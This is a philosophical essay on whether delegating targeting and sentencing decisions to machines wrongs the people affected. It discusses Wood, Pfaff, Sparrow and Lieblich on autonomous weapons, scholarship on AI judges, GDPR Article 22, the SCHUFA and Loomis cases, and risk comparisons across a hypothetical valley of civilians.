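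Wood calls a system "will-extending" if it carries out what its user has already decided, and "will-offloading" if it leads the user to hand over his judgment. He considers decision support the typical case of offloading, because the officer sees the machine's answer first and it influences whatever he thinks afterwards. An officer who simply defers to the machine has become a cog, even if he makes every final choice. This reverses the ranking in the nine-country survey, where people were more comfortable with software that identifies targets than with a machine that attacks by itself.

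One could object that whoever sets up a decision-support system also has a goal, chooses the criteria and uses the software to carry out his will. Wood replies that someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole attack beforehand, knowing that he can't step in later, whereas the user of decision support gets involved after the system has produced its output.

That is a fair description of a conscientious officer with an autonomous weapon. But a lazy officer could leave the manufacturer's settings unchanged and send the missile to an area that planning software suggested, and he would have offloaded his judgment just as completely. Wood also accepts that good design and training can make decision support an aid to judgment. So the contrast seems to depend more on how people use the two kinds of system than on the systems themselves. Wood overstates his case when he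 writes that anyone who defers to a machine stops acting as an agent. A patient who takes her doctor's advice still makes a decision, at least if she has some reason to trust him and would object to an obvious mistake, such as a plan to remove the wrong kidney.

Wood defends control and responsibility, which are not the same as respect. He argues that someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun and uses it with gross negligence. That seems right, but it means that a person can control a weapon without showing any regard for those it may hit. If the officer respects the man on the track in the autonomous case, it is because he took care over the description, not because he had control.

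Limits set before launch also can't reflect reasons that appear only afterwards. A missile that circles for three hours could still be searching after a truce has begun. Wood answers that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, but that takes only a second or two. He accepts that precautions probably have to become more extensive as the time and distance between launch and impact grow, and he rules out weapons that go on learning after deployment. Most of his examples are also about tanks. An officer can know before launch that a tank will still be a tank hours later, but a soldier may surrender in that time.

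### A bill in Congress

American lawmakers face the same disagreement about what control means. The Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (2026), an opinion column, urges support for the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a bipartisan bill associated with Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs. According to the column, the bill would require meaningful human control and, for five years, require someone to verify AI-generated targets against a source that doesn't use AI. The bill was still a proposal when the column appeared on 5 August 2026.

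The effect of the first requirement depends on how the law defines it. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and had in mind control over individual attacks. Wood objects that this reading amounts to a disguised ban and would also rule out anti-missile defences that have to react faster than a person can. On his own reading, the officer who draws a box on a map and describes his targets carefully already has meaningful control. The autonomous strike on the man on the track could therefore be illegal on Article 36's reading and lawful on Wood's.

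The second requirement is more definite, and it deals with the difficulty of checking software against itself. In the decision-support case, the officer could easily meet it for the man on the track by looking at the unprocessed video and seeing the mortar. For a name that software has drawn from phone records, an analyst might need days to find a source that doesn't depend on AI. An army that wanted a hundred such names by morning would have to accept far fewer.

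## Machine judgment in courts and public offices

Many countries limit what software may decide about their own citizens, and Pfaff thinks the reasons also apply to war. In The Strategy Bridge, he argues that if it seems wrong to let a machine impose a legal penalty, even a correct one, it seems "even more wrong" to let a machine decide who lives and dies.

An argument from a lesser wrong to a greater one works only if both share whatever makes the lesser one wrong. A court wrongs a man if it convicts him without letting him call his witnesses. Death is worse than prison, but a sniper doesn't have to hear an enemy's witnesses before shooting him. So Pfaff first has to explain what would be wrong with a correct sentence from a machine.

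Suppose a shop assistant pleads guilty to stealing £4,000 from her employer. The right sentence is six months in prison, and the court's software gives her six months. Like the man on the track, she can only complain about how the decision came about.

### What a judge can do for the accused

Pfaff's first reason is that a machine cannot put itself in the defendant's position and ask whether it would have done the same. He thinks doing so matters because empathy can give a judge further reasons to punish or to hold back. A judge who imagines being short of money with a child at home may think to ask what the £4,000 was for. But this makes empathy a means of finding the right sentence, and in this case the software has already produced it. Empathy is also unreliable, because judges find some lives much easier to imagine than others.

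His second reason is that a human judge can work out what is relevant during the case. If the assistant mentions that her employer had withheld three months' wages, a judge can see that this matters and ask for the payslips, even though no form had a box for it. Pfaff calls a machine's judgment "impersonal and pre-determined", which fairly describes a checklist or a scoring formula. It fits newer software less well, since a language model can read a plea in ordinary words and respond to a point its makers never listed. The model might respond badly, but that is a concern about its accuracy rather than about whether its judgment is pre-determined.

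A better, related argument is that courts owe a defendant a hearing even when it makes no difference to the result. Suppose a human judge writes "six months" on a card before the assistant's hearing, listens politely to everyone, and then reads out the card. The sentence is right, but he has wronged her because nothing she said could have changed it. Pfaff needs a case like this, in which a correct decision still wrongs someone, but the judge here is a person. Software that would have shortened the sentence on learning about the wages would have given her more of a hearing than he did.

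### A judge who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy the people who judge should also be liable to be judged. A juror who convicts a thief this year could be on trial next year, under the same law and before a similar jury. They call this a "there but for the grace of god" dynamic, and think it makes the verdict a case of citizens ruling themselves. They admit that juries did not arise for this reason, but think it is among the best reasons to keep them. On their view, the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until robots can also be put on trial.

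This would explain why it is wrong for a machine to pass sentence even when the sentence is correct. It also doesn't depend on anyone's imagination, since the police can arrest an unimaginative juror as easily as any other. But judges often can't fully trade places with the people they judge. A judge whom no court could deport may order a foreigner's deportation, and a judge of sixty may sentence a boy of fifteen. If those judgments are legitimate, it must be enough that the judge is subject to the law in general. And if a parliament adopted sentencing software, every member who voted for it would be subject to it too.

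In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) accepts that role reversal is necessary when judges are human, but argues that it serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. One such end could be restraint, because people are less likely to support savage penalties they might suffer themselves. The citizens who set a machine's penalties would have the same reason to keep them moderate.

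In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that role reversal makes mercy easier, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh is less sure. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016), he imagines a human interviewer rating each offender's remorse from one to ten, and a machine giving lighter sentences for higher ratings. He suspects that people might come to find the program good enough, though it seems crude at first.

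MacIntosh's machine seems to give offenders a discount rather than mercy. If everyone who scores eight gets two months off, an offender who scores eight can demand that reduction, but nobody can demand mercy. So Henderson and Brennan-Marquez may well be right that something is lost. But the shop assistant has no more right to mercy than the man on the track, so it is hard to see how the loss gives her grounds for complaint.

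### The duty to exercise discretion

The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti connect how public offices treat citizens with how enemies are treated in war. Pfaff drew on their chapter, *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (2016). Lieblich presented the chapter's argument to the governments discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in a talk, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (2016).

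Lieblich starts from the wars that advanced armies now mostly fight, against armed groups in places without an effective government. There the army has something like an official's power over individuals, so it should follow the basic rules that govern officials. One rule is that an official with discretion must use it in each case and may not bind herself in advance. Lieblich gives two reasons. Considering a person's particular case shows respect for that person, and decisions turn out better over time if officials can adjust them to things they did not foresee.

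The law of war requires armies to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Lieblich reads this as a duty to exercise discretion until the last moment before firing. An autonomous weapon follows algorithms that people set in advance. It cannot think about its own thinking, which he calls metacognition and considers necessary for true discretion. He concludes that an officer who launches such a weapon acts arbitrarily, even if the results are good.

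Lieblich cites *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, but the case supports a weaker rule than his. The ministry could give firms grants towards new equipment, but it had decided to give none for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent millions of pounds on gas cylinders at about £20 each and received nothing. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, holding that a ministry could have a firm rule provided that it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. On this principle, an office could let software apply the £25 rule, so long as somebody read the letters from applicants who thought they deserved an exception.

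Lieblich anticipates the reply that the officer exercises discretion when he launches the weapon. He answers that an officer who can't predict what the weapon will do has not really decided, and that a weapon he can predict exactly is too simple to meet the law's complex standards. The missile on the track is simple and fairly predictable, but the officer has sent it to a place where little can go wrong. Lieblich doubts that such places are common enough to matter. He may be right about most recent wars, but their rarity is a reason to restrict where armies use these weapons and is no objection to the strike on the track.

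He also thinks enemy soldiers are owed some discretion. People usually justify killing soldiers by the threat they pose, and a soldier who has surrendered or is badly wounded poses none, so someone has to judge whether a particular soldier is still a threat. This is a fair point, but the answer is plain in the case of the man on the track.

Lieblich has a better answer than most critics to the comparison of autonomous weapons with bullets and shells. He says bullets and shells land too soon for circumstances to change much. Mines can wait for years, and he accepts that they may be objectionable for the same reason as autonomous weapons. His position is consistent, but it makes the length of the delay more important than the kind of thing that selects the target. An autonomous missile that circled all night would then be much worse than a shell, but one that struck twenty seconds after launch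 would be little worse.

Armies also deliberately limit their soldiers' discretion. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an order gives a soldier a reason not to act on some of his other reasons. The sniper told to shoot anyone with a mortar isn't supposed to reconsider each time whether to shoot. Lieblich could rightly reply that the sniper always keeps some discretion, because he must still refuse a plainly unlawful order, but on the track there is nothing unlawful for him to refuse.

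### The case for rules

In 1974 Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave fifty American federal judges identical files on a set of offenders and asked how they would sentence each one. For one extortionist, the proposed sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. Sentences also differ by race. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2023 that Black men's federal sentences were about 13 per cent longer than White men's after it allowed for differences such as criminal history, though its data could not include everything that judges properly consider.

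MacIntosh thinks the rule of law is meant to let people live under principles that apply to everyone impartially, but that these principles have to be administered by people who are biased, tired and weak-willed. Machines need not have these faults, and he writes that "robots are algorithm-driven; and so, in its fullest fruition, is law". He therefore thinks anyone committed to the rule of law should want to automate it as far as possible.

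Fallible people would have to design the machines, but they could take their time and have colleagues and interest groups check their work. No single machine would have to master the whole of law, just as the police officer who gathers evidence needn't know how to choose a jury. Courts, too, stay open even though they sometimes convict the wrong person. MacIntosh thinks a machine need only do its own part at least as well as the people who do it now. On his account, officials who score refugees' applications against a checklist are already very slow cogs in a machine that policymakers designed.

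This is a serious challenge to Pfaff, because applying one rule to everyone can be a form of respect. It treats the shop assistant as a person who stole £4,000, and disregards her accent and whether she reminds the judge of his daughter. She might reasonably prefer a machine that can't see her as an individual, as Pfaff worries, to a judge who dislikes people like her.

One could object that law isn't like an algorithm. MacIntosh distinguishes a rote conception of law, as a set of clear rules, from a deliberation conception, as a continuing argument about what ambiguous rules mean. The rote conception fits parking fines and most income tax, but the deliberation conception fits hard court cases much better. He thinks software could handle even those cases. It would randomly pick one of the readings the two sides proposed, search past cases for statements that supported it, and try another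 reading if it found none. It would then publish the supporting argument with the verdict. He thinks people who didn't know about the random choice might find the result perfectly plausible.

If they did know, the losing side would surely be angry, because the published argument wouldn't be the reason they lost, and the software would have produced one for their side just as readily. MacIntosh points out that human judges also tend to settle on a reading before looking for support. But an honest judge believes that her reading is the better one, and a good argument might change her mind. Choosing at random is fair only if the readings are equally good, just as the medic may toss her coin only because her patients have equal claims.

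A single rule for everyone also repeats its mistakes everywhere. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, note that one human official decides a limited number of cases, while a small error in software can affect a large part of the population. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, software spread people's yearly income evenly over every fortnight and demanded money back from those who seemed to have claimed too much. A student who worked all summer and claimed benefits in term time would wrongly appear to have been overpaid. The government raised hundreds of thousands of debts that people did not owe. But a prejudiced judge leaves no written copy of the rule he follows, while an automated system can have a written decision rule, which Orwat and colleagues report can serve as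 evidence of discrimination.

MacIntosh doesn't think today's machines could take over everything. He writes that knowing what law is includes knowing that one should sometimes break it, so a machine that obeyed blindly would not fully understand it. He also holds that a device should choose its own behaviour only when it can do the right things for the right reasons in the setting where people use it, a test the missile would fail if it chooses anything at all.

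### Where the law draws the line

A 1995 European directive gave people the right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced that rule in 2018 and covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. Lieblich takes the 1995 rule as a sign that states would not accept for their own citizens what autonomous weapons do to foreigners.

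Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in, give her side, and contest the result. Criminal courts come under a separate directive with a similar rule. The exception for decisions authorised by law suggests that lawmakers did not think it wrong in itself for a mere instrument to decide about people. The safeguards are closer to *British Oxygen*, since they mainly give people someone who will listen.

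Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an office might seem able to avoid it by having a clerk sign whatever the computer produces. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have been answerable under Article 22, since the agency would have made no decision and the lender could not have explained the score.

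Under the ruling, whether a score merely supports a decision or counts as the decision itself depends on how people use it. The ruling doesn't apply to armies at war, but by the same reasoning a target list would count as a decision if officers approved nearly every name without checking it.

In February 2025 the court added a right to an explanation, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, how the agency had used her data to reach that result, and that giving her only a formula would not be enough.

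In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would state when organisations may rely on solely automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that a company can treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed their position on the GDPR changes on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will start once Parliament has agreed its own position. Article 22 still applies in its current form until the new law is in force.

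The best-known American case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and to driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely offenders are to reoffend. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed. The company treated the program's weighting of factors as a trade secret, so he could not challenge it.

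The court upheld the sentence, but held that judges may not use such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that a score may not be the determining factor. It also required that judges receive written warnings, including that the scores are based on data about groups and that some studies suggest the scores rate minority offenders as higher risks too often. The trial judge had given other reasons for the sentence and said he would have imposed the same one without the score, which mattered to the court's decision.

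*Loomis* relies heavily on what a judge reports about his own reasoning. Because people readily defer to machine advice, even an honest judge may be unable to tell how far the score influenced him. The European test at least depends on conduct that an outsider can check. If a bank refuses almost everyone with a low score, it is drawing strongly on the score, whatever its staff believe.

### From the courtroom to the track

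A criminal sentence condemns someone for what she did, and this may be the best reason not to let machines pass sentence. MacIntosh allows in a footnote that a judge might be obliged to have certain feelings when she sentences someone, because she expresses the community's disapproval. If software sends the shop assistant to prison for the correct six months, it isn't clear that anyone has condemned her, and without condemnation her sentence is only confinement. But the man on the track has committed no crime and the officer doesn't condemn him, so this reason for human judges, which depends on blame, doesn't support the objection about killing him.

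A man whom an officer selects to be killed in war gets no hearing, however the officer selects him. Pfaff grants in The Strategy Bridge that a battlefield is no place to negotiate, and asks only for a human who can consider the reasons against the killing. The comparison with a trial gives little support to that demand, because a trial also lets the accused answer.

Pfaff also concedes that a state owes its own citizens more than it owes enemy civilians. It may have to secure justice for its citizens and not for foreigners, but it must not treat foreigners unjustly. He infers that a state that would not use autonomous weapons on its own territory should not use them on the enemy's. Lieblich similarly argues that because people have equal moral worth, a state may not treat enemy civilians in ways it would never treat its own.

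This is a good test if the conditions being compared are the same. No government shells its own towns in peacetime, but that alone doesn't make artillery wrong in war. The test should ask what an army would use to drive invaders out of its own towns while its own people were still there. Pfaff accepts that a state might choose autonomous weapons in that case because they killed fewer of those people. If it would, his principle gives no reason against using them abroad under the same conditions.

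Some differences between courts and war make using a machine worse in war. The shop assistant can appeal to a human, and a higher court can release her after a month, but nobody can undo the strike. A judge must also usually sentence a guilty person, whereas the law of war permits attacks but never requires them. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) argues on this basis that people's capacity to do more than the law demands is central to regulating war, even if machines follow the rules better. So discretion may matter more on the track than in court, though the officer exercised some discretion when he decided to launch.

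The courtroom is an especially poor model for the civilians Pfaff is most concerned about. A farmer who lives beside the track isn't accused of anything, and a strike that risks killing him isn't a judgment on him. He is more like someone who lives beside a main road. Officials who set the speed limit there decide how much danger to impose on people they will never meet, without holding a hearing for each household. They may well use software to predict crashes, and the residents have no complaint about that as long as a person decides how many deaths a faster road is worth.

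## Acting for the sake of the persons affected

A farmer who lives beside the track may not much mind whether a person or a machine picks the targets, as long as he is not attacked. Pfaff's answer to the delegation objection starts from this interest in staying alive. He accepts that autonomous weapons may break the personal relation that Sparrow thinks respect requires, but argues that an army can also respect people by acting for their sake.

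Pfaff takes this idea from the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum, whose *Ethics for Adversaries* (2000) is about professionals who claim a moral permission to harm others. In the passage Pfaff quotes in The Strategy Bridge, Applbaum says that if following a general principle sometimes benefits a person and never disadvantages him, people who follow it "can be understood to act for the sake of that person". For example, a landlord who fits smoke alarms while his tenants are at work acts for their sake, although none of them asked him to. Pfaff argues that if machines are more precise than soldiers, and don't kill out of revenge, rage or tiredness, using them puts nobody at greater risk. He concludes that states may then use them, and perhaps must, and that doing so respects the people affected even when the machine makes every decision.

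Let $h_i$ be person $i$'s risk of death if the army sends human soldiers, and $m_i$ the same person's risk if it sends the machine. Pfaff's condition is that $m_i \le h_i$ for every person, and $m_i < h_i$ for at least one. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement. Applbaum's principle is slightly more demanding, because it applies to each person separately. If a shepherd's risk is the same either way, the army doesn't make things worse for him by sending the machine, but it doesn't act for his sake either.

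The army's reasons matter too. Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* lists reasons militaries want autonomous weapons: an enemy can jam the radio links of remotely piloted aircraft, air combat may become too fast for people, and operators cost money. An army that bought the weapons for these reasons might make the farmer safer by accident. It would act for his sake only if it were prepared to stop using them where they put him in more danger.

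### Whether machines lower the risk

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could fight more lawfully than soldiers do. Sparrow reports Arkin's argument that robots will have better sensors, combine information faster, and be free of fear, anger and the biases that distort human judgment. They can also take risks that an army shouldn't ask of a soldier. A nineteen-year-old who sees something move in a dark doorway may shoot because waiting another second could kill him, but an army can build a robot that waits, because it can accept losing the robot. Arkin also cites the attitudes and conduct of American soldiers in Iraq, and Sparrow agrees that people are quite bad at behaving ethically in war.

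Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", software that makes robots comply with ethical requirements. Sparrow objects that ethics isn't a set of clear rules with a fixed order of priority. Another proposal is that the robot should ask a human whenever it is unsure. But a robot that can't judge a hard case probably can't tell that the case is hard. If it mistakes the shouting boy at the checkpoint for an attacker, it may not be unsure enough to ask.

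In 2016, Sparrow accepted that machines might outperform people against aircraft, tanks or warships in a confined area, but he expected them to fail in crowded towns for the foreseeable future. Image recognition has improved a great deal since. If he is still even roughly right, Pfaff's answer works best in places such as the sea, where it matters less because there are few civilians for an accurate machine to spare.

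A person's total risk also depends on how likely a war is. In *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* (2020), Pfaff warns that new technologies can make the use of force more likely even while they reduce individual risk. Suppose machines cut the farmer's chance of dying in a war from 1.0 to 0.2 per cent, but raise the chance of a war in the next ten years from 10 to 60 per cent. His overall risk rises from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Someone making the delegation objection can set aside the worry that machines make wars easier to start, but Pfaff can't, because his answer depends on people ending up no less safe.

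### A thousand civilians

Even if machines lower the average risk, they may raise it for some people. Suppose 1,000 civilians live in a valley where an army is fighting, 800 of them in a town and 200 on farms. Soldiers are frightened in the narrow streets and shoot too readily, so they endanger townspeople more than farmers. The machine is much safer in the streets, but it sometimes mistakes an irrigation pipe for a mortar. The table shows each person's risk of death and the expected number of deaths under three policies.

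| Policy | Each of 800 townspeople | Each of 200 farmers | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers everywhere | 1.0% | 0.5% | 8 + 1 = 9 |
| Machine everywhere | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.6 + 1.6 = 3.2 |
| Machine in town, soldiers on the farms | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.6 + 1 = 2.6 |

Using the machine everywhere prevents nearly six deaths on average, but it fails Pfaff's condition because it puts 200 people in more danger. The army could tell a farmer among them that it had acted for the good of the valley, but not that it had acted for his sake.

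Jenkins and Purves propose a weaker test in their own *Robots and Respect*. They suggest that if an army could permissibly send soldiers but expects autonomous weapons to cause fewer civilian casualties, using the weapons is consistent with an intuitive understanding of respect. The machine passes this test because only the total number of casualties has to fall. The suggestion is plausible, since an army that could easily have prevented six deaths but didn't would show civilians little respect. But Pfaff makes the stronger claim that using the machine demonstrates respect for the people it affects, and making 800 townspeople safer doesn't demonstrate respect for a farmer.

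Applbaum distinguishes helping people overall from leaving nobody worse off. He imagines a campaign strategist who smears an opponent and deceives the voters. The strategist might claim that this does more good than harm, or that it benefits some people and burdens no one. Applbaum thinks people easily confuse the two claims. Only the second would justify much, and it is false, though the first may be true. He says the same of other professions that work by opposing someone.

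In the valley, the army could do better than using only soldiers or only the machine by sending the machine into the town and soldiers to the farms. Nobody would then face more risk than with soldiers alone, and expected deaths would be the lowest of the three policies. So Pfaff's condition can be useful even when a machine fails it, because an army that took it seriously would look for the people whom the machine puts at greater risk.

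If the army can't separate the two areas, the condition may be too strict. Choosing soldiers adds 0.8 percentage points to each townsperson's risk, while choosing the machine adds 0.3 points to each farmer's. Someone who compares one person's complaint with another's, instead of adding up deaths, might still side with the townsperson. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, also defend autonomous weapons without relying on totals. They think the crucial question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly, and that some autonomous weapons will. A farmer might have to accept a fair policy that made him slightly less safe, but the army still wouldn't have adopted it for his sake.

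### Before and after the event

Suppose engineers improve the machine until everyone's risk falls from 1.0 to 0.2 per cent. Pfaff's condition now seems to hold for all 1,000 people. On average, the soldiers would have killed ten of them and the machine kills two. If the soldiers' mistakes and the machine's are unrelated, those two probably aren't among the ten. There is about an 86 per cent chance that the machine will kill at least one person whom the soldiers would have spared, and that person is worse off. If "never" in Applbaum's principle covers actual outcomes, the condition will usually fail.

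Pfaff must therefore mean risk before the event, a reasonable reading that fits his wording about putting people "at more risk". A vaccine may very occasionally harm a child who would never have caught the disease, but a doctor who gives it still acts for the child's sake. She can truthfully tell the parents that it was the safer choice for their child, given everything anyone knew at the time.

The condition then depends on what people know. If the army doesn't know who in the valley is a farmer, then as far as it can tell, the original machine cuts everyone's risk from 0.9 to 0.32 per cent, and the condition holds for everybody. Once the army learns who carries pipes, the condition fails for 200 people. An army could therefore meet the condition by deliberately not finding out who carries pipes. To prevent this, we should judge the risk by what the army could reasonably have learned, just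 as we expect a doctor to ask about allergies before giving an injection.

### Enemy combatants

More accurate weapons are bad for the man on the track. If soldiers would have missed him in the dark half the time and the missile would miss only one time in ten, the missile raises his risk of death from 50 to 90 per cent. Pfaff writes that such weapons wouldn't put any persons at more risk, but combatants are persons too.

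Pfaff could restrict the condition to harms that people have a claim against. The officer may lawfully kill the man, so making him easier to kill might not take away anything he has a right to. But this would show only that the higher risk doesn't wrong him. A tax office has every right to buy better software that catches more cheats, but it doesn't buy the software for the cheats' sake.

The condition might hold for combatants if machines changed how armies fight. A robot that doesn't have to protect itself could approach the man and give him a chance to surrender. A machine without anger might also be less likely than a soldier to shoot prisoners. Over a whole war, even combatants could then be safer. Wounded men might still be worse off, as the farmers were. Sparrow points out that it may be extremely hard for a computer to tell an unconscious soldier from one lying in ambush. He mentions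 the idea of every combatant carrying a "surrender beacon", but an unconscious man can't switch one on.

None of this helps the man on the track, though Pfaff may not be troubled by that, since his main concern is for civilians.

### Perfection or the human average

Sparrow suggests that where innocent lives are at stake, the standard is perfection, and he rejects the average soldier as the measure. A soldier who carelessly kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by saying that others kill three. Soldiers seldom behave perfectly, but any of them could avoid ever deliberately attacking a civilian, so it is reasonable to demand this. Sparrow thinks it makes sense to use a machine that we can't reasonably expect to meet this standard only if the number of civilian deaths is all that matters.

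Sparrow is right about the soldier, but it is a general who chooses between soldiers and machines. If she sends ten thousand frightened teenagers into a town, she knows that some will wrongly kill civilians, although each could refrain. Those killings would be the soldiers' own crimes, whereas the machine's errors might be her responsibility. This difference may affect whom we should blame, but it's hard to see why a townsperson should face five times the risk because of it.

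Sparrow's charge also applies better to Arkin than to Pfaff. Pfaff's condition compares each person's risk under the machine with the same person's risk under soldiers, rather than adding up deaths, so someone who cares about what we owe to each individual could accept it. Sparrow suspects that the "merely statistical" discrimination of robots may not satisfy such a person, but a general's knowledge of how her soldiers will behave is statistical too.

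Sparrow does have a point about the comparison with actual soldiers. Tahzib, in *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, quotes Raz's view that denying a person what he is due can harm him even if it leaves him no worse off. Suppose properly trained soldiers would have exposed each townsperson to a 0.1 per cent risk. The machine, at 0.2 per cent, is a great improvement on the soldiers the army has, but it is twice as dangerous as the soldiers the army ought to have. An army shouldn't get credit for respecting people by training its soldiers badly and then replacing them.

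The same goes for an army that protects its soldiers at civilians' expense. McMahan argues in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* that soldiers fighting for unjust aims may not kill extra civilians to make themselves safer. If an army's soldiers do this, showing that a robot harms fewer civilians than they do proves little. Any army should also expect more restraint from a robot than from a frightened soldier, because the robot has no life to protect.

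### A choice under threat

Civilians will probably prefer whichever army is less likely to kill them, and a defender of autonomous weapons could treat this preference as consent. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone attacks on al-Qaeda to operations by the Pakistani army, because the army was much more destructive. He calls the appeal to consent a red herring. The civilians may have voted against their own government, or their country may be the victim of an unjust attack. The invading army in effect tells them that it will threaten them with its soldiers unless they let it risk their lives with robots. Sparrow thinks that if they choose the robots, their choice is coerced and hardly justifies using them.

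Sparrow is right that the civilians' preference doesn't give the army permission to fight. A woman who begs a mugger to take her watch instead of her wedding ring isn't giving him the watch as a gift, but she would have a further complaint if he took the ring. Similarly, if an attack is permissible for other reasons, an army that ignores the civilians' preference treats them worse than one that listens. Sparrow thinks that any force in the appeal to their preference comes from the lives saved. Yet the preference would surely also count if the civilians wanted soldiers they could plead with, at a slightly higher risk.

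Pfaff doesn't rely on consent. In a footnote, he reports Applbaum's view that avoiding outcomes that are worse for some and better for nobody can be fair, and can warrant overriding consent. This is easier to accept when people had no chance to answer than when they said no. If a village council votes against machines even though it knows soldiers are more dangerous, an army that sends the machines anyway may save lives, but it would be odd to say that it respects the villagers by doing so.

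### Cancelling a wrong or outweighing it

Suppose the machine makes every civilian safer and nobody has refused it. A defender of the delegation objection could still say that letting a machine make the choice wrongs people, even if they are safer. Whether she is right depends on whether the benefit cancels the wrong, leaving nobody with a complaint, or only outweighs it, so that the act is justified although someone still has a complaint.

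If a man pulls a stranger out of the path of a speeding cyclist without asking, she has nothing to complain about. If a father reads his daughter's diary, discovers that she is in danger and saves her life, he was probably right to read it, but he still owes her an apology. People object to strangers grabbing them mainly because it frightens or hurts them, so a large enough benefit can remove the objection. The daughter objects to someone else reading what she wrote for herself, and saving her life doesn't remove that objection.

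The delegation objection is meant to be like the daughter's complaint, since it is supposed to hold even when the machine decides correctly. If the objection is sound, lower risk can outweigh the wrong but not remove it. Pfaff's claim that using the machine demonstrates respect doesn't refute the objection, because a person can show respect in one way and fail to show it in another, as the father did.

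Applbaum allows for a closer connection between benefit and respect. He argues that the person is inviolable, not the right, so violating someone's right might sometimes express her inviolable status. She could reasonably accept this if upholding the right would make some people worse off and nobody better off. But he thinks adversary professions typically don't meet such conditions, and an army would find them hard to meet too, since more accurate weapons usually make enemy combatants worse off.

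The defender also faces a difficulty when everyone does gain. *The Conflict between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle*, by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, argues that anyone who gives weight to fairness apart from people's well-being must sometimes favour rules that make everyone worse off. If all 1,000 civilians are safer with the machine, a defender who insists on soldiers puts each of them in more danger out of respect for them. Real choices rarely benefit everyone, and in war the enemy's combatants will usually lose, but Kaplow and Shavell think the problem for fairness remains.

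Their argument counts heavily against an absolute version of the delegation objection, because it's hard to explain to someone why respecting her requires making her more likely to die. It is weaker against a version on which greater safety can outweigh the wrong. A defender of that version would insist on using soldiers instead of the machine only when the machine made people just slightly safer, which isn't obviously absurd.

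The strength of the objection to be outweighed depends on what the machine has to decide. If the officer has decided, for good reasons, that men carrying mortars may be attacked in a certain place, the farmer's main complaint is about the risk of a mistake, and lowering that risk largely answers it. But if the machine has to decide who counts as "hostile", as it did with the boy at the checkpoint, a lower risk doesn't answer the complaint that nobody considered whether it was right to shoot him.
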